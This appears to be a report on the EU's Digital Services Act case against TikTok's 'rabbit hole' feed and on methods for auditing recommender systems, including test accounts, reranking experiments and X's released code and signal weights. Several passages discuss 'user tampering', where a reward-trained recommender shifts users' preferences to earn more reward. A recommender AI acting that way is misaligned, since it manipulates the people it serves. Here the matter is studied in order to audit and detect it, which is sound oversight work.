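The Commission's proceedings against TikTok, opened on 19 February 2024, covered the rabbit hole effect from the start, as Slaughter and May note. The Commission has since dealt with the case in parts.

| Date | Subject | Step |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Researchers' access to public data | Preliminary findings |
| December 2025 | Advertising transparency | Closed after TikTok made binding commitments |
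| 6 February 2026 | Addictive design | Preliminary findings |
| 24 July 2026 | Minors' accounts | Preliminary findings |
| 6 November 2026 | Rabbit holes | Preliminary findings |

In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the February findings, the Commission lists features that keep people watching, including infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender. The November findings concern what people see while they watch. Fixing one problem would not necessarily fix the other, because a person could spend five hours on a varied feed, or twenty minutes on nothing but videos about weight loss.

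In July the Commission objected that minors can make their accounts public, and that TikTok can then recommend videos by 16- and 17-year-olds to any user. It wants TikTok to stop recommending minors' videos to other users through the For You feed. The November findings are instead about what young people and vulnerable adults watch.

TikTok rejects the November findings. A spokesperson said the Commission had made "fundamentally inaccurate" statements that distorted the platform's architecture, and that users have direct and intuitive control over what they see, according to AsiaOne's *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026). The statement does not identify which claims about the architecture are wrong. TikTok had called the February findings "categorically false", as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*.

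The Commission has not yet made a final decision. TikTok can now examine the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission will consult the European Board for Digital Services. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. A decision may take some time. Isola told Stokel-Walker in February that the process after an earlier set of preliminary findings had lasted a year or more. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, a German digital rights group, counts the November findings as the fifth against TikTok in its commentary *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026), and complains that none has yet had far-reaching consequences.

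The case could affect other platforms. The Commission is separately investigating rabbit holes on Facebook and Instagram. Its KIDS Act, proposed in September 2026, would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Officials told journalists that the TikTok investigation directly inspired this provision.

### TikTok's own risk assessment

TikTok had already described the problem in its 2025 risk assessment under the Act, where it calls repeated videos on a similar theme "Concentrated Content". According to Isola, TikTok acknowledges there that recommendations based on past engagement may narrow what people see, and that repeated viewing may harm their wellbeing even when every video follows the rules. The dispute is therefore mainly about how large the risk is and whether TikTok's measures reduce it.

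TikTok's main measure is *dispersion*, the use of models that avoid recommending a series of similar videos on certain themes. According to *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026), these themes include borderline extreme dieting and fitness, adult nudity and sexual activity, and accounts of mental health problems. TikTok doesn't disclose how much repetition it tolerates, only that it adjusts its tolerance "based on the latest information". An outsider can't tell whether it allows two or twenty diet videos in every fifty.

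TikTok rates the severity of this risk as Medium-High, its probability as Likely, and the risk remaining after its measures as Medium. But these ratings cover the whole category of "Online Engagement Risks", which also includes extended use, social comparison and, for minors, dangerous challenges. Reducing dangerous challenges could therefore lower the rating even if rabbit holes became worse. TikTok also uses one set of ratings for minors and adults, although it describes the risks to each group separately.

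A more basic problem is that the figures behind the Medium rating count removed videos. From the third quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025, TikTok removed 20,766 videos under its policy on suicide and self-harm after user reports, and 57,325 under its policy on dangerous activities and challenges. Isola objects that dispersion applies to videos TikTok *doesn't* remove, so removals can't show whether someone still gets a fifth video on the same theme. The objection seems decisive, because both invented feeds above could consist entirely of permitted videos, and neither would then add to the removal count.

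TikTok also reports that 2,619,937 users in the EU were filtering out hashtags or keywords in March 2025. The figure shows that people use the tool, but not what they saw afterwards. Chapman and Steinberg note that nobody can tell from such a number whether the filter is working.

### Evidence that would show whether dispersion works

TikTok could test dispersion by randomly assigning users to different versions and comparing their feeds. It has already had a suitable comparison group. *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a sealed document, first reported by Bloomberg, which shows that TikTok withheld a safety change from 10% of its US users, or 15 million people, to measure the effect on engagement. The change was meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The teenager whose account TikTok reviewed was in this group, and the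 reviewers wrote that the change's protections "did not take effect on this user by design".

Comparing theme shares and streaks between that group and everyone else would show directly how much the change reduced repetition. But this case also shows why a company shouldn't withhold a protection from vulnerable people for the sake of a test. It could instead compare its current dispersion with a stronger version, or introduce a new protection for different users on randomly chosen dates.

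The results would need to cover the most exposed users as well as the average. Suppose that sad videos make up 1% of the feed for 990 people and 73% for ten others. The average share is 1.72%. If dispersion halves the share for the 990 but leaves it unchanged for the ten, the average falls to about 1.23%. TikTok could truthfully report a 29% drop, although the people most at risk saw no change. A better report would give the share of users, by age group, who see more than, say, 25 videos on a sensitive theme in any 50.

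TikTok has measured the effects of other safety features. US court documents show that it ran experiments on its screen-time tools and found that minors' use changed by about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 at weekends, according to an expert for the plaintiffs. A senior executive had indicated that TikTok could accept a 5% fall in time spent among minors and excessive users. Chapman and Steinberg caution that most of the released documents support the plaintiffs' arguments, and that the companies haven't yet had a full opportunity to present other evidence. The documents released by February 2026 also contained little information about the recommender itself.

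Another lawsuit may involve more relevant data. New York alleges that TikTok gave thousands of users, including children, non-working versions of safety tools such as "Algo Refresh", which is supposed to reset recommendations (Jones, 2026, *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges*). TikTok disputes the allegations (Tech Times UK, 2026, *TikTok Gave Kids Fake 'Placebo' Safety Buttons in Twisted Tests*). If they are true, the company may have records that show whether a real refresh changed people's feeds more than a fake one did.

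Even a large drop in repetition wouldn't prove that people feel better. To show that, TikTok would also have to ask users in each group about their mood, sleep or body image, preferably over several weeks.

### The feed's push and the viewer's choice

Amnesty International has published two major studies of TikTok's feed, the more recent of which it carried out in France and published in October 2025. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* (Dittmer, 2026) describes how a child's account could go in less than an hour from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones, some about suicidal thoughts. Dittmer also cites the Molly Rose Foundation, which warned that risks to children on TikTok had increased between 2023 and 2025. TikTok has repeatedly disputed such findings and pointed to its rules and user tools.

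Amnesty's result is good evidence that the feed *can* narrow very quickly. It doesn't show how many children this happens to, because the outcome depends on how the account is used. If every sad video is watched to the end, the feed will probably show more of them than it would to a child who skips most of them. TikTok's review of the teenager's account concerns a real person, but his 73% reflects both what the feed offered and how he responded to it.

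These two causes are hard to separate, as a small calculation shows. Suppose 5% of the videos in a random feed are sad, and a personalised feed raises this to 30% for someone who lingers on them. One viewer watches every video for the same time, while another watches sad videos four times as long as other videos. The table gives the share of viewing time each would spend on sad videos in each feed.

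| | Watches all videos equally | Watches sad videos four times as long |
|---|---|---|
| Random feed, 5% sad | 5% | 17% |
| Personalised feed, 30% sad | 30% | 63% |

The total increase is 58 percentage points, from 5% to 63%. Counting the viewer's habit first attributes 12 points to the habit and 46 to the feed. Counting the feed first attributes 25 points to the feed and 33 to the habit. Neither order is more correct. The feed also reached 30% only because the viewer lingered on sad videos. Weeks of such videos might in turn strengthen the habit, which would be a preference shift.

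Article 35 is about whether a platform's measures work, so the useful comparison is between two feeds for the same kind of viewer, and regulators don't need to divide the blame in this way. In the example, someone who lingers on sad videos spends 63% of their viewing time on them in one feed and 17% in the other. The habit is the same in both, so the difference comes from the feed. Amnesty's studies and the review of the teenager's account lack this comparison, but TikTok could make it with its own users.

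### What is public about the feed's training

The Commission has named some signals TikTok uses, including watching and liking, but it has not said how TikTok trains the feed. Several methods described earlier could produce "more of the same". A supervised ranker could predict a longer viewing time for diet videos after someone has watched a few. A similarity-based retrieval stage could find more videos similar to those in the user's history. A reward-trained policy could have learned that diet videos keep this kind of user in the app. TikTok may well combine all three. The findings do not show that it plans several videos ahead or tries to change what users want.

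Investigators could identify the pattern without knowing its cause. One official said that the tests "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". But to design a remedy, engineers need to know where the system uses viewing time. If it is one of the responses that a ranker predicts, they could set its weight to zero. If it is part of a reward, they would have to retrain the policy. Viewing time could also help determine which videos count as similar, as positive clicks do at Kuaishou. In that case, the embeddings would keep grouping diet videos with whatever the same people watched, even after the ranker stopped using viewing time.

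An order to "disable viewing time" could thus lead to a small change in one formula or to retraining most of the system. The system could also keep favouring the same theme because of likes, since people unhappy with their bodies may like weight-loss videos as well as watch them. After any such change, the Commission would need to check whether theme shares, streaks and persistence had fallen.

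## Testing a recommender from outside

Researchers and regulators can examine a feed without help from the company that runs it. They can run *test accounts*, usually controlled by a script, and record what the system recommends to them. They can collect records that real users donate, or ask volunteers to install browser tools that record or reorder their feeds. They can also help users test their own suspicions. Each method is suited to different causal questions, so even a careful audit can miss the harm that prompted it.

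### Three kinds of measure

Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, divide audit measures into three kinds.

- *Associational* measures describe what happens under the current system, such as the share of diet videos in teenagers' feeds.
- *Interventional* measures describe what would happen after a change, such as how many diet videos a teenager would see after starting to skip them.
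- *Counterfactual* measures describe how one person's past could have gone differently. An example is whether a teenager whose feed is full of diet videos would have a more varied one now if they had skipped the first few.

An interventional measure shows how a feed affects its users if the auditor changes the recommendations and observes what people do. If the auditor instead changes users' behaviour and observes the recommendations, the measure shows how the feed responds to them.

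| Method | What the auditor changes | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Test accounts | An account's behaviour or profile | How does the feed respond to this kind of user? |
| Donated data and recording tools | Usually nothing | What did these people see, and what did they do? |
| Reranking tools | What people see | What would a different feed do to people? |
| Audits led by users | Often one trait of an invented person | Would I see something else if I were older or lived elsewhere? |

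Test accounts come closest to giving a counterfactual measure, which none of these methods gives directly because nobody can rerun a person's past. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), an audit of TikTok, copies accounts after a shared initial run and compares feed controls across the copies.

### How far users can steer their feeds

Sharma and colleagues also propose measures of users' control over their own recommendations. *Reachability* is how far a user can raise the chance of seeing a given item by changing their own behaviour. Earlier versions looked one step ahead. Over k steps, the formula is

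R = max E[ P(Aₜ₊ₖ = j | do(Oₜ = f₁(Aₜ)), …, do(Oₜ₊ₖ₋₁ = fₖ(Aₜ₊ₖ₋₁))) ]

Here Aₜ is the item the system recommends at time t, Oₜ is the user's rating of it, and j is the item the user hopes to see. Each rule f gives a response to whatever item appears, and "do" means that the user gives that response instead of their usual one. E averages over the items that might appear along the way, and max picks the most effective rules.

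Suppose a feed shows one video at a time, with a 10% chance of chess and a 90% chance of cooking. Skipping a cooking video raises the chance of chess by 10 percentage points, liking a chess video raises it by 30, and liking a cooking video changes nothing. Someone who wants chess should skip cooking and like chess. After one step, the average chance of chess is 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.22. The second step brings the average to 0.34 if the first video was about cooking and 0.58 if it was about chess. Two-step reachability is therefore 0.9 × 0.34 + 0.1 × 0.58 = 0.364, and its ratio to the starting chance, about 3.6, is called the *lift*.

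A counterfactual version keeps the items the user saw and changes only the ratings. If this user saw two cooking videos and liked both, their chance of being recommended chess is still 10%, but it would be 30% if they had skipped both. Sharma and colleagues argue that a narrow feed doesn't violate a user's agency if different past behaviour would have broadened it. That seems too generous to platforms whose users don't know which responses affect their recommendations.

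*Stability* is how little other people's behaviour affects a user's recommendations. The instability of user u with respect to user v is

I = max E[ d( P(Aᵘₜ₊ₖ | do(v responds by f₁, …, fₖ)), P(Aᵘₜ₊ₖ) ) ]

where d is a distance between two sets of probabilities. Suppose the most that v can do is move u's chances from 10% chess and 90% cooking to 30% and 70%. If d is half the sum of the absolute changes, the instability is (0.2 + 0.2) ÷ 2 = 0.2. High instability makes it easier for sellers or campaigners to manipulate other people's feeds.

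Sharma and colleagues used a million film ratings from MovieLens to compare matrix factorisation with a recurrent network, which reads each user's history in order. Matrix factorisation gave users higher reachability on average, but the network's recommendations were more stable. Under matrix factorisation, most pairs of users had an instability near 0 or near 1, so one user could usually change another's list either hardly at all or almost completely. The network had no cluster near 1. Very active raters also influenced others more than moderately active raters did, with average instabilities of 0.30 and 0.19 under matrix factorisation.

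The team also varied how randomly the matrix factorisation system chose films. It picked each film with a probability proportional to e^(β × predicted rating), so a higher β means less randomness. At β = 5, several lifts were around 1,000. At β = 0.8, most were barely above 1 and the best were around 10. Recommendations also became more stable on average as β rose, so less randomness improved both measures. (The paper's introduction and conclusion describe parts of this result differently, but these are the experimental findings.)

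Some of that effect is arithmetic, because one extra star in a film's predicted rating multiplies its weight by 148 at β = 5 but by only 2.2 at β = 0.8. Even after a lift of 1,000, a film can have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being recommended, so an audit should report the final probability as well as the lift.

An auditor without access to the model can estimate these measures by changing the response rules slightly in both directions and comparing the outputs. In the experiments, this method found the same instability as one that used the model's internals, but smaller lifts. The researchers could read exact probabilities, though, while an outsider on a live platform sees only the chosen items and would need many accounts to estimate each probability.

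### What test accounts can show

The simplest test account has no history. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026) used bots that opened YouTube's French "National News" section during the 2022 presidential campaign in a browser without cookies, then followed four autoplay videos. This kind of test shows what YouTube offers a user with no history. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) notes that the advantage of automated audits is that users' own activity doesn't obscure the system's starting point.

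Testing personalisation is harder. An account that poses as a 55-year-old conservative usually differs from one that poses as a 25-year-old progressive in both its profile and its clicks, so the auditor can't tell which of them the platform responded to. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, separate the two by holding behaviour b fixed and changing only a profile signal s:

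effect = E[Y | s₁, b] − E[Y | s₀, b]

Y can be any result of interest, such as the share of toxic posts.

The team ran 1,120 accounts on X from 5 to 28 November 2024, with 80 accounts for each of 14 personas based on US survey data. The language model GPT-4o received the persona and each post, then chose whether to like the post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. Some accounts with the same persona showed a different age, gender or location to the platform. Every account used both X's algorithmic feed and its chronological one, so the two feeds could also be compared. The changes below are relative, so toxic posts rose from 3.9% of the chronological feed to about 5.4% of the algorithmic one.

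| Type of post | Share of chronological feed | Change in algorithmic feed | Left-leaning personas | Right-leaning personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1%* | −1.4%* | −17.0% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0%* |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |

\* The 95% confidence interval includes zero.

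The algorithmic feed also draws on accounts the user doesn't follow, so these figures show the effect of switching feeds, not of ranking alone.

Changing the profile signals had little effect on average, and none of the 18 average effects remained significant after Morosini and colleagues corrected for the number of tests. But 26 of the 252 effects on single personas were significant, about twice as many as chance would produce, and joint tests confirmed that the effects differed between personas. A platform may therefore treat particular groups differently even when an audit finds no average effect. The team calls the persona-level analysis exploratory because each condition had only 20 accounts per persona. All the accounts were also new, and X might give profile signals less weight for established users.

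### Can a scripted account detect user tampering?

User tampering occurs when a policy changes what people want as a means to more reward. A scripted account has no preferences to change, and it will follow the same preset rules for what to click even after a thousand extreme posts. On this argument, a scripted account shows how the policy responds to a type of behaviour but not how the policy affects people. *Evaluating recommender systems* (2023), a report by Pattrn Analytics & Intelligence for the UK regulator Ofcom, records a similar criticism, that studies with such accounts leave out user agency.

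An auditor using a script could still find signs of tampering in the policy's choices, although the argument is right about preference shifts. The recommender in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation had data only on articles and clicks, so it would probably have treated a script with the same click rates much as it treated the simulated users. The auditor would have seen a run of articles from the opposing side, which the account rarely clicked, followed by articles from the account's own side. This pattern would justify suspicion but wouldn't prove tampering, since a system still learning the user's tastes could also produce it.

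An auditor could instead give the account preferences that change. If the auditor assumes that opposing articles harden people's views, as that simulation did, the account will click more on its own side's articles after seeing opposing ones. Without that assumption, its click rate will stay the same. The result depends on the auditor's assumption about people, and the feed's output can't show which assumption is right. *Evaluating recommender systems* calls findings from simulations speculative because they show what might happen if users behave in a certain way.

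Bots behave more realistically when they replay real users' viewing histories. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023), all the bots first watch the same videos from a real user's history, so that YouTube has the same information about each. Some bots then continue the user's viewing while others follow fixed rules, and comparing them separates the recommender's effect on what an account watches from the user's own choices. But a recorded history stays the same whatever YouTube recommends, so the bots can't show how new recommendations would have changed the person.

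Accounts driven by language models don't solve the problem by themselves. Morosini and colleagues say their agents' attributes and behaviour are "not shaped by platform interaction". GPT-4o received each post with the same persona and no memory of earlier posts. This was sensible for their question, because changes in the agents' behaviour would have been hard to separate from the effects of age or location. But it also means that the argument about scripts applies fully to these agents.

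An agent that remembered its feed could change its behaviour, but perhaps not as a person would. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026), a study of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, warns that such agents' behaviour may not reflect stable individual preferences. An auditor would at least need to give identical agents a random feed, to see how much their behaviour drifts without the recommender. Even then, the result would show how the feed affects a language model rather than a person.

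An audit therefore needs human participants to find out whether a feed changes people. Proving tampering takes further evidence, because a feed can change users without having learned to do so to increase its reward. That evidence has to come from the platform's rewards and logs.

### Recording and reranking real feeds

Donated data shows what real people saw, but their feeds also reflect their own choices. If conservatives see more conservative posts, the cause could be the ranking or the accounts they follow. A recording tool can separate these causes by capturing each person's feed with and without the ranking.

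Gauthier and colleagues compared X's algorithmic and chronological feeds in an experiment. Volunteers ran a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in both feeds, then uploaded the file. Conservative posts were 19.9% more common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and liberal posts were 3.1% more common. Posts from political activists were 27.4% more common, while those from news organisations were 58.1% less common. The experiment compared each person's two feeds with each other, so differences between people can't explain these results.

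The results for conservative posts are close to those of Morosini and colleagues, although one study used people in 2023 and the other used language models in 2024. Conservative posts made up about 15% of the chronological feed in both. But liberal posts made up 32% of the volunteers' chronological feeds and 6.5% of the artificial accounts' feeds. The studies classified posts differently, which may explain much of the gap. The language model also chose which accounts each persona followed, so the artificial feeds may not have resembled real ones.

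Reranking tools go further and change what people see. A browser extension intercepts the posts the platform sends, and a separate server scores and reorders them before the user sees them. Researchers can then test how a different feed affects people without needing the platform's cooperation.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used this method on X with 1,256 participants. After three days without changes, they altered the feeds for a week. They moved posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party down some people's feeds and added more of these posts to others'. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer such posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and those who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder than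 theirs. Both estimates are uncertain, with confidence intervals running from just beyond zero to more than 4 degrees.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test, with 9,386 people on Facebook, X and Reddit for six months around the 2024 US election. They randomly assigned people to the platforms' own rankings or to one of five alternatives, such as promoting constructive posts or adding news from credible sources. Together, the alternatives reduced an index of hostility between parties by about 0.03 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one by about 1.5 degrees.

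Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. Reports of positive experiences fell slightly, and Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being or news knowledge. These small effects are good evidence that a platform could reduce hostility a little without people using it much less. The experiment changed only desktop feeds, so effects might be larger if a platform changed its mobile app too. The main weakness is that many people dropped out. Of the 17,095 who installed the extension, 9,386 qualified for the analysis, and the final survey received 3,739 responses. Dropout did not differ significantly between the groups.

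Gauthier and colleagues, by contrast, found that switching X's algorithm on or off had no significant effect on hostility between parties. The results are compatible because the experiments changed the feed in different ways. Piccardi and colleagues targeted hostile posts directly, whereas switching to a chronological feed can leave plenty of them in place. Whether the algorithm polarises people therefore depends on the feed that would replace it.

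When researchers rerank a platform's feed, the platform keeps learning from participants' clicks on the altered feed and may start sending them different posts. The measured effect then combines the researchers' ranking with the platform's response to it, so reranking doesn't isolate the platform's own policy.

### Audits led by users

Users may notice problems that professional auditors would not think to test. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Why am I seeing this*, built a tool for people who suspect, for example, that they see jewellery adverts because they are women. A language model generates profiles and browsing histories for several fictional people who differ mainly in one trait. The tool loads this data into a browser, visits real websites and compares the adverts. The comparison therefore measures the effect of intervening on the trait, provided that the rest of the generated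 data stays the same.

That condition may not hold, because experts who reviewed the personas noted some stereotyping, although they found them consistent and credible overall. If the invented woman's browsing history contains more shopping than the invented man's, the test may measure the response to shopping rather than to gender. The 15 people who tried the tool found it useful, but a test with few adverts can detect only large differences. Twenty independent adverts per persona are enough to distinguish a 20% share from a 60% share, but far too few to distinguish 5% from 7%.

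Communities can also shape an audit that researchers carry out. *Empire Amplifier* (2026) examined whether YouTube prioritises content the researchers call colonial. They ran test accounts on machines in Kyrgyzstan, with Kyrgyz as the preferred language, and recorded videos from the homepage, search, autoplay and sidebar. They used each account only once so that earlier tests couldn't affect later ones. Tests run from California with English settings might have missed the problem.

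### How many accounts an audit needs

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether harmful videos make up 5% of one group's feed and 7% of another's. The standard formula for the number of videos per group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% of cases with no difference, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With p₁ = 0.05 and p₂ = 0.07, n is about 2,200, or 11 accounts that each see 200 videos.

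But the formula assumes that every video is independent, and personalisation makes videos in the same feed alike. If m is the number of videos per account and ρ (rho) is the correlation between them, the auditor must multiply n by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 200 videos per account and a correlation of 0.05 between videos shown to the same account, the design effect is 10.95, so the audit needs about 121 accounts per group instead of 11. If 5% of videos are harmful on average, even this small correlation means that the underlying rates of different accounts have a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. Some accounts would see almost no harmful videos and others would see 15%.

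Ignoring the correlation can lead to false accusations. An auditor who used 11 accounts per group and treated the 2,200 videos as independent would find a significant difference more than half the time, even if the two groups' true rates were identical.

Longer runs do little to help.

| Videos per account | Accounts per group | Videos per group |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 153 | 7,650 |
| 200 | 121 | 24,200 |
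| 400 | 116 | 46,400 |

The audit would need about 110 accounts per group regardless of run length. Many short runs use fewer resources, as long as the harm appears early. Detecting a feed that narrows only after several hundred videos still requires long runs.

The 20 accounts per condition on X saw about 180 posts each. If posts within the same account also had a correlation of 0.05, a simple comparison of two such groups could reliably distinguish a rate of 5% only from rates of about 10.5% or higher. Morosini and colleagues used a more precise method, comparing each account's two feeds, but the calculation shows why effects on single personas are hard to establish.

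### Exploration and retraining

Recommenders sometimes show items for which their predictions are uncertain, to collect data on how users respond. This *exploration* can give two identical accounts different feeds, so auditors need several copies of each account to measure how much feeds vary by chance. A single harmful video on a new account may come from exploration rather than from anything the account did.

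Exploration can also hide real differences. Suppose 40% of the videos shown to new accounts are exploratory, and 5% of those are harmful in both groups. If the personalised videos are 5% harmful in one group and 7% in the other, the overall rates are 5% and 6.2%. Detecting that gap takes about 315 accounts per group, compared with 121 if every video were personalised. *Evaluating recommender systems* says test accounts work best for studying a user's first 10 to 20 interactions, because realistic long histories are hard to fake. But a recommender has the least data about a user at that stage, so it may be exploring the most.

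A continually retrained system changes during the audit. YouTube's reward-trained model, for example, learned from data less than a day old. If an auditor tests one group in the first week and the other in the second, a change in the model could be mistaken for a difference between the groups. Running both groups at the same time avoids this, and Morosini and colleagues also adjusted for the day in their analysis of profile signals.

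All the accounts running on one day may get the same unusual version of the model, so averaging that out takes more days rather than more accounts. Gauthier and colleagues point out that platforms can also change their algorithms during a study without the researchers knowing. An audit therefore describes the versions that ran during it. To check whether a platform has made a promised change, an auditor can rerun the same scripts afterwards, but a difference could still come from new uploads or the week's news. The platform could largely rule out those other causes by introducing the change for randomly chosen accounts first.

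## What access an audit needs: code, weights, rewards, logs and experiments

Tests from outside can show that a feed repeats diet videos or favours one party's posts, but they rarely show why. To find the cause, an auditor needs the company's code, the numbers that set the recommender's priorities, the trained model, its logs or the results of the company's experiments. X has published its recommender in instalments and left out something different each time, which makes it a good case for judging how useful each of these is.

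"Weights" has several meanings here. *Signal weights* are the few numbers by which X multiplies its predictions, such as 5 for a reply. *Model parameters*, which engineers also call weights, are the numbers inside the neural network that makes those predictions. The *importance weights* in YouTube's training formula, discussed below with logs, are ratios of probabilities.

### Four releases

Twitter first published its algorithm on 31 March 2023. X published a new one on 20 January 2026, and Elon Musk promised an update every four weeks, as PPC Land (2026) reported. The next major releases came in May and August.

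| | March 2023 | January 2026 | May 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal weights | Yes, separately from the code | No | No | Yes |
| Code for training the ranker | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Trained ranker | No | No | Small demonstration model | No production model |
| Data | No | No | Demonstration set of sports posts | Synthetic data |

People outside X could read the January code but could not run it (Bessi, 2026, *xAI*). The May release added 18,263 lines, including the code that places advertisements and a service called Grox, which classifies posts by topic and checks them for spam and rule-breaking. It also contained a working pipeline with a small trained model, but the signal weights were still missing.

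X filled that gap on 13 August by publishing its working signal weights, its visibility filters and the code it uses to train and serve the ranker, according to Antipov (2026) in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like").

### What code can settle

Code is good evidence of which steps exist and in what order they run. According to X's documentation, for example, the two-tower retrieval described earlier runs before a ranker. The ranker is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. The documentation lists 15 actions for the transformer to predict, but *For You Algorithm Deep Dive* (dicemanorama, 2026) counts 19 in the May code.

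A mask inside the transformer stops candidate posts from attending to one another. Each post's score therefore depends on the user and the post, not on the other posts in the batch, so X can store and reuse scores. The mask also prevents the transformer from lowering a post's score when similar posts will appear beside it, so any limit on repetition within a page has to come from a later step.

The code contains such a step for authors. If an author already has k higher-scoring posts among the candidates, the next one's score is multiplied by

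(1 − floor) × decayᵏ + floor

The August settings are a decay of 0.5 and a floor of 0.25. If the formula is the same as in May, an author's second post keeps 62.5% of its score and the third keeps 44%. This makes it easy to check a claim that X limits how often one account appears. But if ten accounts each posted once about dieting, none of those posts would lose any score at this step. Antipov describes another component that moves similar posts apart. It would break up streaks, but every other post in the feed might still have the same theme.

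Code can also show what kind of recommender a platform runs. X says its ranker predicts engagement, and its documentation doesn't mention reinforcement learning. The ranker's score covers one post at one moment and has no separate term for later rewards. If this description is accurate, X combines similarity-based retrieval with a supervised ranker. The documentation may be incomplete, but engineers can now check it against the training code.

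Code is much weaker evidence of what a trained model favours. Gregor Wiedemann, a computational social scientist quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, says that earlier code directly showed a preference for Musk's posts, whereas any such bias would now be inside the model. According to dicemanorama, the model receives an embedding of each post's author, so it could learn to favour one account even if no code names it. Wiedemann also argues that the model has learned that anger keeps people on the platform. The January code can't show whether he is right, because the evidence would be in the trained parameters and the data.

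Auditors also have to check that the company runs the code it published. X's documentation describes the January code as "representative" of the internal model except for some scaling changes, according to PPC Land. In July 2026 Musk promised to open the entire codebase and invite outside reviewers to compare it with X's production servers, according to The News International's *Elon Musk announces plan to open-source X codebase with 'no exceptions'* (2026). No results of such a review seem to have appeared by early December. A reviewer could run a random sample of real feed requests through the published code with the production model and check whether it returns the same posts in the same order as X's production servers did.

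### Signal weights and rewards

The signal weights reflect the company's judgement about which responses matter, so they settle claims that the rest of the code leaves open. They are often stored separately from that code. In *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, ernests found that Twitter's code in 2023 contained only zeros as placeholders for the weights, and the real values were in a separate repository. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* that platforms keep such numbers apart because they adjust them often.

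| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Negative feedback, such as "not interested" | −74 | −43.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

The 2023 figures for negative feedback and reports come from Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*. CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* gives the 2023 weight of a reply as 27 reposts, twice the value in the table. Twitter changed the file soon after releasing it, which may explain the difference.

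Changing these weights can reverse a ranking even if every prediction stays the same. Suppose a user has a 20% chance of liking post P and a 1% chance of replying to it, and the chances for post Q are 5% and 2%. With the 2026 weights for these two actions alone, P scores 0.150 and Q 0.125, so P comes first. With the 2023 weights, P scores 0.235 and Q 0.295, so Q comes first. The January release did not include the signal weights, so a reader could not have worked out either order.

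But signal weights are easy to misread without the predictions they multiply. After the August release, people calculated that one report cancels 468 likes, since 234 ÷ 0.5 = 468. X clarified the next day, as Antipov describes, that the weights apply to the *probability* that this viewer will like or report the post. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so for a post with average probabilities, the expected reports cancel less than 47% (468 ÷ 1,000) of what the expected likes add. An auditor still needs the model to find posts for which the balance is different.

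The size of a multiplier is also a poor guide to how many people see a post. The 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by two to four. Narayanan points out that the tweets' reach could have risen by less than twofold or more than fourfold, because reach depends on which other tweets compete for the same place in the feed and on how users respond.

For a reward-trained recommender, the equivalent disclosure is the reward formula, the discount factor and the length of time over which rewards count. These would show how far ahead the company trains the policy to maximize reward, which an auditor often can't tell from outputs alone. If the reward comes from another neural network, as at Kuaishou, the auditor needs that network too. None of this would show what the policy has learned to do. A policy rewarded for several hours of viewing could earn that reward by helping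 people find a good series or by user tampering.

For retrieval by similarity, the equivalent disclosure is the rule for choosing training pairs. With it, an auditor could determine whether viewing time affects which videos count as similar.

### The trained model and its data

An auditor with access to the production model could change one input at a time and measure the exact effect. To check for favouritism, they could change a post's author, keep the text and the user the same, and compare the scores. In a two-tower model, they could find the posts whose embeddings are nearest to a given user's, or test whether the embeddings encode gender. In a reward-trained policy, they could read each item's probability directly instead of estimating it from many test accounts.

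X has not released that model. The one in the May release has two layers and embeddings of 256 numbers, and comes with about 537,000 sports posts to try it on. According to X's documentation, quoted by onyxdigital (2026), production "uses a larger model with more layers and wider embeddings". The small model is useful for learning how the stages fit together, but testing it for political bias on sports posts would show nothing about the feed people see. The trained parameters and the live search indexes were still missing after August, according to *What's missing* (2026), an anonymous guide to the code.

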